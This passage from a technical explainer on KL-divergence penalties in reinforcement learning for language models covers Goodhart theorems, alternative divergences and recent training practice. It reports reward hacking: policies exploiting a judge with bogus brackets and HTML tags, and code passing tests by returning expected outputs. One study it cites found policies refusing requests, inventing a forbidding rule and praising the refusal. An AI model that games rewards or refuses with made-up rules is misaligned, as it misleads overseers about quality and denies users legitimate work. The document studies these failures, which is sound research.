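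The policy's mean reward is about 10,000, and at a KL coefficient of 1 the penalty subtracts only 0.08 from it. If the huge reward is an error, the policy has gained almost nothing in true quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value increases. The proof constructs a policy under which rewards above a threshold t occur with probability c/t. This adds about c to the mean reward, while the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such policies can have very high proxy rewards and be no better than the reference model.

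The contrasting theorem assumes that the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent error, that both quality and error are light-tailed, and that true quality has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the KL coefficient approaches zero, so overoptimization does not occur in the limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a 7-billion-parameter chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. On random strings of tokens, its scores were harder to classify, while those of the other, smaller reward model looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, which is very different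 from the one-in-a-million example. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

Light tails alone do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true quality are not independent, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain the success of RLHF. Their theorem about heavy tails doesn't apply to bounded rewards, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, although these rewards can still be wrong.

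One response to these problems is to measure divergence differently. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a penalty on individual actions can fail. For example, a small change in steering can put a car in a very different place. They proposed penalizing divergence in the states the policy visits (its occupancy measure) instead. The distinction matters less for a chatbot answering one prompt, where the state is the text so far. Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence between occupancy measures has the same weakness with heavy tails.

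Laidlaw and colleagues' later work therefore uses the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π, ref) = Σ π(y)² / ref(y) − 1

In the one-in-a-million example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100, while the KL divergence is 0.08. A policy can raise the mean of any reward by at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. In the example, this limit is 10 × 1,000, or 10,000, which is almost exactly the actual increase. Keeping the chi-squared divergence small therefore limits how much reward a policy can gain from rare outputs, as long as the standard deviation is finite.

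The same inequality gives a guarantee about true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference, and measure both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ] / ρ

If ρ is 0.8, the χ² divergence is 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. The χ² divergence is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on probability ratios rather than their logarithms, and those ratios can be extremely large over a long response.

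Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, object to using a pretrained model as the reference. Such a model only predicts what people would do, and in unfamiliar situations it has to leave some probability for behavior that a trusted person would never choose. Suppose it assigns 99.9% probability to the hypothesis that the person never takes some action, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that the person always does. The model then gives the action a probability of 0.001, so a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence from the model of only 6.9 nats. If the person in fact never takes the action, the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

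Their theoretical remedy is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible theory assigns to it and gives the remaining probability to asking for help. In the example, the action would have zero probability, so no finite reward could outweigh the penalty for taking it. Such a reference would need an explicit set of theories about the person, which a language model does not provide.

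### Experiments from 2026

In recent tests, the penalty helped most clearly when the reward was easy to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a small language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the difference was small (20.7% against 24.2%) and within the variation between runs.

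When an automatic check of the answer and its format replaced the judge, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and barely changed the larger model's. The penalty had kept a policy from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, but it also slowed legitimate learning.

Other tests found less protection. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They tried KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1 and saw similar reward hacking throughout. In their other runs, which used no penalty, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to refuse a request, invent a rule that forbade it and then praise the refusal, and the gold judge gave these responses high scores. A rising gold reward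 is therefore weaker evidence of quality when a policy can fool the gold judge.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that adding a KL penalty only marginally changed how policies searched for loopholes in the rules of their training environments. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was the model's own confidence in its answers, which it can raise without writing better code. A KL coefficient of 0.005 slowed the collapse in performance but did not prevent it, and by the end the policy's outputs had almost no variety with or without the penalty. Because the coefficient was so small, this result is only weak evidence about what a strong penalty could do.

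A KL penalty of ordinary strength may fail to stop a hack. If the reference model produces an exploit with probability q, a policy that always produces it incurs a penalty of β · ln(1/q). With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for a one-in-a-million exploit is 0.28 points of reward, which deters the policy only if the exploit gains less than that. The penalty is even smaller for exploits that the reference model produces more often, such as the carbon chains in Jaques and colleagues' molecule experiment.

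When a hack and an honest answer earn the same reward, the optimal policy under the penalty keeps their probabilities in the same ratio as the reference model, because it multiplies both by the same factor. If the reference model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time, about 9% of the optimal policy's successful answers are cheats, whatever the value of β. Without the penalty, training could push that share toward zero or 100%.

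*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case in which a stronger penalty increased hacking. Training with a weaker penalty had reduced hacking below its baseline level. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the policy close to the base model's mixture of honest and dishonest successes. In such cases, the penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

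## When do developers drop, reset or replace the penalty?

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a range of penalty coefficients and got the best results at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02. Labelers gave poor ratings to the models trained at β = 0 and β = 2. Many developers of reasoning models now set β to 0. They train mostly on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that KL penalties became less common with the move to these rewards, and that many teams that adapted RLHF code for reasoning turned them off.

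### Why verifiable rewards changed the case

The penalty was partly meant to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is reliable. A program that compares answers isn't limited to such a range, because it gives a correct answer the same score however unusual the reasoning before it. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

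When the KL penalty is part of the reward, long reasoning can also make the penalty much larger than the reward for a correct answer. A 10,000-token solution that averages 0.1 nats of divergence per token has a total of 1,000 nats. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that solution would lose 20 points, while a correct answer might earn 1. DeepSeek-AI similarly argues that PPO's usual penalty can discourage long responses simply because they are long. GRPO avoids this by putting the penalty in the loss, where each token is penalized only for its own divergence.

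The reference model also takes memory and compute. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64 gigabytes, and it must process every token the policy generates. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of that size on batches of 8,192 responses, each up to 20,480 tokens long. A reference model would have had to score up to 168 million tokens per batch.

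Automatic checks still make mistakes, and policies can exploit them. Yu and colleagues rewrote their math problems so that every answer was an integer, because programs that parse formulas sometimes misread them. A program can pass its tests by returning the expected outputs without solving the problem, and a check on the final answer doesn't detect bad reasoning. The case for dropping the penalty is therefore stronger for integer-answer math than for code with a few weak tests.

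### From a small β to none

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) used β = 0.04 with a learned reward model and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. It also described an iterative version of GRPO. In each round, developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10% older data, and then replace the reference with the current policy. Resetting the reference makes sense because the new reward model should be reliable on text like the current policy's.

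DeepSeek-AI kept the resets but dropped the learned reward model when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. DeepSeek-AI explained that a policy moves far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that resets balance exploration against stability. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the resets from the rest of the training method.

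DeepSeek-AI left β at 0.001 when it moved from R1-Zero to R1, and used other methods where it wanted tighter control. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so when training R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. It used learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

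*DAPO* removed the penalty. Yu and colleagues reasoned that a model learning long chains of thought can diverge greatly from its starting point anyway, so "this restriction is not necessary". Their system scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. They attribute the gain, step by step, to five other changes, and no comparison isolates the effect of removing the penalty.

DAPO's early runs lost variety, with nearly identical responses to some prompts. DAPO addressed this by raising PPO's upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability.

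Direct comparisons give some support for removing the penalty. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and it did better with no penalty than with any of the alternatives, which all used β = 0.1. The developers of Skywork-OR1, another 2025 reasoning model, found that the penalty pulled the model back toward the reference in a later stage of training and stalled progress, so they set β to 0. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO's performance neither rose nor fell steadily with β, so a smaller value is not always better.

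Some developers still used the penalty in 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes a k2 penalty in Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and a penalty in the reward in REINFORCE++. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers argued for keeping the penalty because their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already reason at length, and so had more worth preserving than the raw pretrained models used in many runs without a penalty. Over more than 2,000 steps, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so when progress on validation problems stalled, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer.

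### What a reset gives up

Suppose training reaches the optimum for its current reference before each reset. The first optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), and the next period multiplies the result by the same factor again. After m periods, the policy is proportional to

ref(y|x) · exp( m · r(x, y)/β )

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/m against the original model. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers at β = 0.72, the better answer's probability rises to 0.80 in the first period, 0.94 in the second and 0.98 in the third. Real runs stop short of each optimum, but the penalty still limits only the drift since the last reset, so with enough resets it places no limit on total drift.

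A reset also reduces the penalty for exploits the model has begun to learn. If the original model produces an exploit once in a million responses, the penalty for always producing it is 13.8β. If the exploit's frequency reaches 10% before a reset, that penalty falls to 2.3β afterward. Developers can still measure divergence from the original model without penalizing it. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with β set to 0. Over about a million responses, the logged KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed.

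### Practice in 2026

By 2026, developers were training models as agents that call tools and act over many turns. According to Lambert's lecture, the penalty is disappearing from published recipes for this training. The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. The developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0.

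A paper's published objective may include a KL penalty that the training run did not use. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, gives GRPO's objective with a k3 penalty but lists a coefficient of 0.0. Some developers keep a small penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 for grade-school math. DeepSeek-AI reported with DeepSeek-V3.2 that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none sometimes works best in mathematics.

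Developers of agents now worry more about drift from the policy that generated the samples. A long task may begin under one version of the policy and end under another. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities than the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability increased when tasks ran past 10 turns and was absent below 5.

Newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities under the training policy and the sampling policy differ too much. One of them, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, measures the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, far outside PPO's usual band, but the difference is only 0.0009. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the band, but the difference is 0.15.

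Penalties to a frozen reference and to the policy that generated the samples often share the symbol β, so their results are easy to confuse. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed at β = 0 when the only reward came at the end of a task. Those models were trained from scratch with no reference model, and the penalty measured divergence from the sampling policy. The collapse is a reason to control that divergence, but it provides little evidence about a penalty to a frozen reference.

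### Training on old samples

Shah and colleagues found a case where a penalty to a fixed reference did help. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating responses with an older copy of the policy while others update the current one. This saves time, but the policy learns from samples it might no longer produce. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 350 steps on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They used samples that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old and set β to 0.005.

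Training without a penalty was unstable. Adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward did not. The same pattern held for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition math with samples 10 updates old. The penalty probably helps because a policy held near a fixed reference model also stays near its own recent versions. But Shah and colleagues compared the penalty only with no penalty, not with newer methods that act on sampling drift directly, so a reference model may not be the best way to get this stability.

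### Forgetting

A policy that changes to solve new problems may lose older skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much a model forgets. Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96, meaning divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. That figure comes from a small image-classification experiment, and the relationship was looser in language models. The divergence is a forward KL, unlike the usual penalty, and developers can compute it without testing every old skill.

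Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. They attribute this to training on the policy's own samples, which tends to produce solutions close to the starting model. If the starting model solves a problem 25% of the time, the nearest policy that always succeeds keeps the model's correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its reverse KL from the starting model is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. Supervised training could instead teach the model to copy one outside solution. If the starting model had a 10⁻²⁰ probability of writing that solution, always writing it would give a reverse KL of about 46 nats.

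This tendency weakens the case for an explicit penalty in short runs on samples from the current policy. It is less reassuring in runs that use old samples or last thousands of steps, where small changes accumulate. If forgetting increases with divergence, resetting the reference model also removes a safeguard against forgetting, because the penalty no longer measures distance from the model whose skills the developers wanted to keep.

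### Reverse KL, forward KL and lost variety

Researchers often blame the direction of the KL penalty for the loss of variety in reinforcement learning. The usual argument starts with a reference that has two peaks, such as an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at −3 and 3, and a policy that can only be a single bell curve.

| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
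| Narrow curve on one peak | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Wide curve over both peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |

A policy that covers only one of the reference's two peaks has a low reverse KL. Its forward KL is high because half of the reference's samples come from the other peak, where the policy's narrow distribution has almost no probability. Minimizing reverse KL therefore favors covering one peak, while minimizing forward KL favors covering both.

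A language model can have more than one peak, however, so it can match a two-peaked reference exactly, which makes both divergences zero. Shah and colleagues summarize *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) as finding that the number of peaks that remain depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference's probabilities.

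The optimal policy shows why. Under the usual reverse KL penalty, the ratio between two responses a and b is

π⋆(a)/π⋆(b) = ref(a)/ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equal probability, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other. The next table shows the optimal probability of the lower-scoring answer.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
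| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 5% |

At β = 0.1, forward and reverse KL give nearly the same result. At β = 0.01, forward KL keeps much more probability on the second answer, but the first is still far more likely under either penalty. Most of the drop in the second answer's probability comes from lowering β.

When solutions earn equal rewards, the optimal policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference, so better optimization cannot add variety if the reference strongly favors one solution. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the optimal policy produces varied outputs. If the reference writes one correct solution 1,000 times as often as another, adding β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, to the rarer solution's reward would make the two equally likely.

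### Other divergences

Both directions of KL belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. With u as the ratio π(y)/ref(y), each has the form

D(π, ref) = Σ ref(y) · f(u)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing u log u gives the reverse KL, −log u gives the forward KL, and (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Another member, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It never exceeds ln 2, so it penalizes missing responses less severely than forward KL does.

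In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models toward a chosen target distribution under several of these divergences. Jensen–Shannon gave a good balance between meeting the target and keeping outputs varied, and often beat forward KL by a wide margin. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to other divergences in *Beyond Reverse KL*. Reverse KL matched human preferences best but produced the least varied text, while Jensen–Shannon came close on preferences with somewhat more variety.

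*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes a method for training with verifiable rewards that penalizes forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence only on problems the starting model already solves reliably. On the remaining problems, the policy explores without that penalty. The method uses responses saved from the starting model, so it doesn't need to keep a reference model running during training. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, it improved both accuracy on a single attempt and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards often improves the first but reduces the second.

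The argument for a chi-squared penalty is about errors in the reward rather than variety. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that KL is too weak to stop a policy from favoring responses that the preference data barely covers. DPO treats a response's reward as β log u, up to a constant, where u is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The paper replaces β log u with β(u + log u), which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL one. If an overrated response has an implied reward of 10β, DPO makes it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference. The new formula makes it about 7.9 times as likely.

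Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy whose responses the data covers well, even if coverage is poor elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty limits gains from rare outputs for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues' proof assumes training on a fixed set of comparisons, so it does not directly apply to PPO or GRPO, which generate new responses throughout training.
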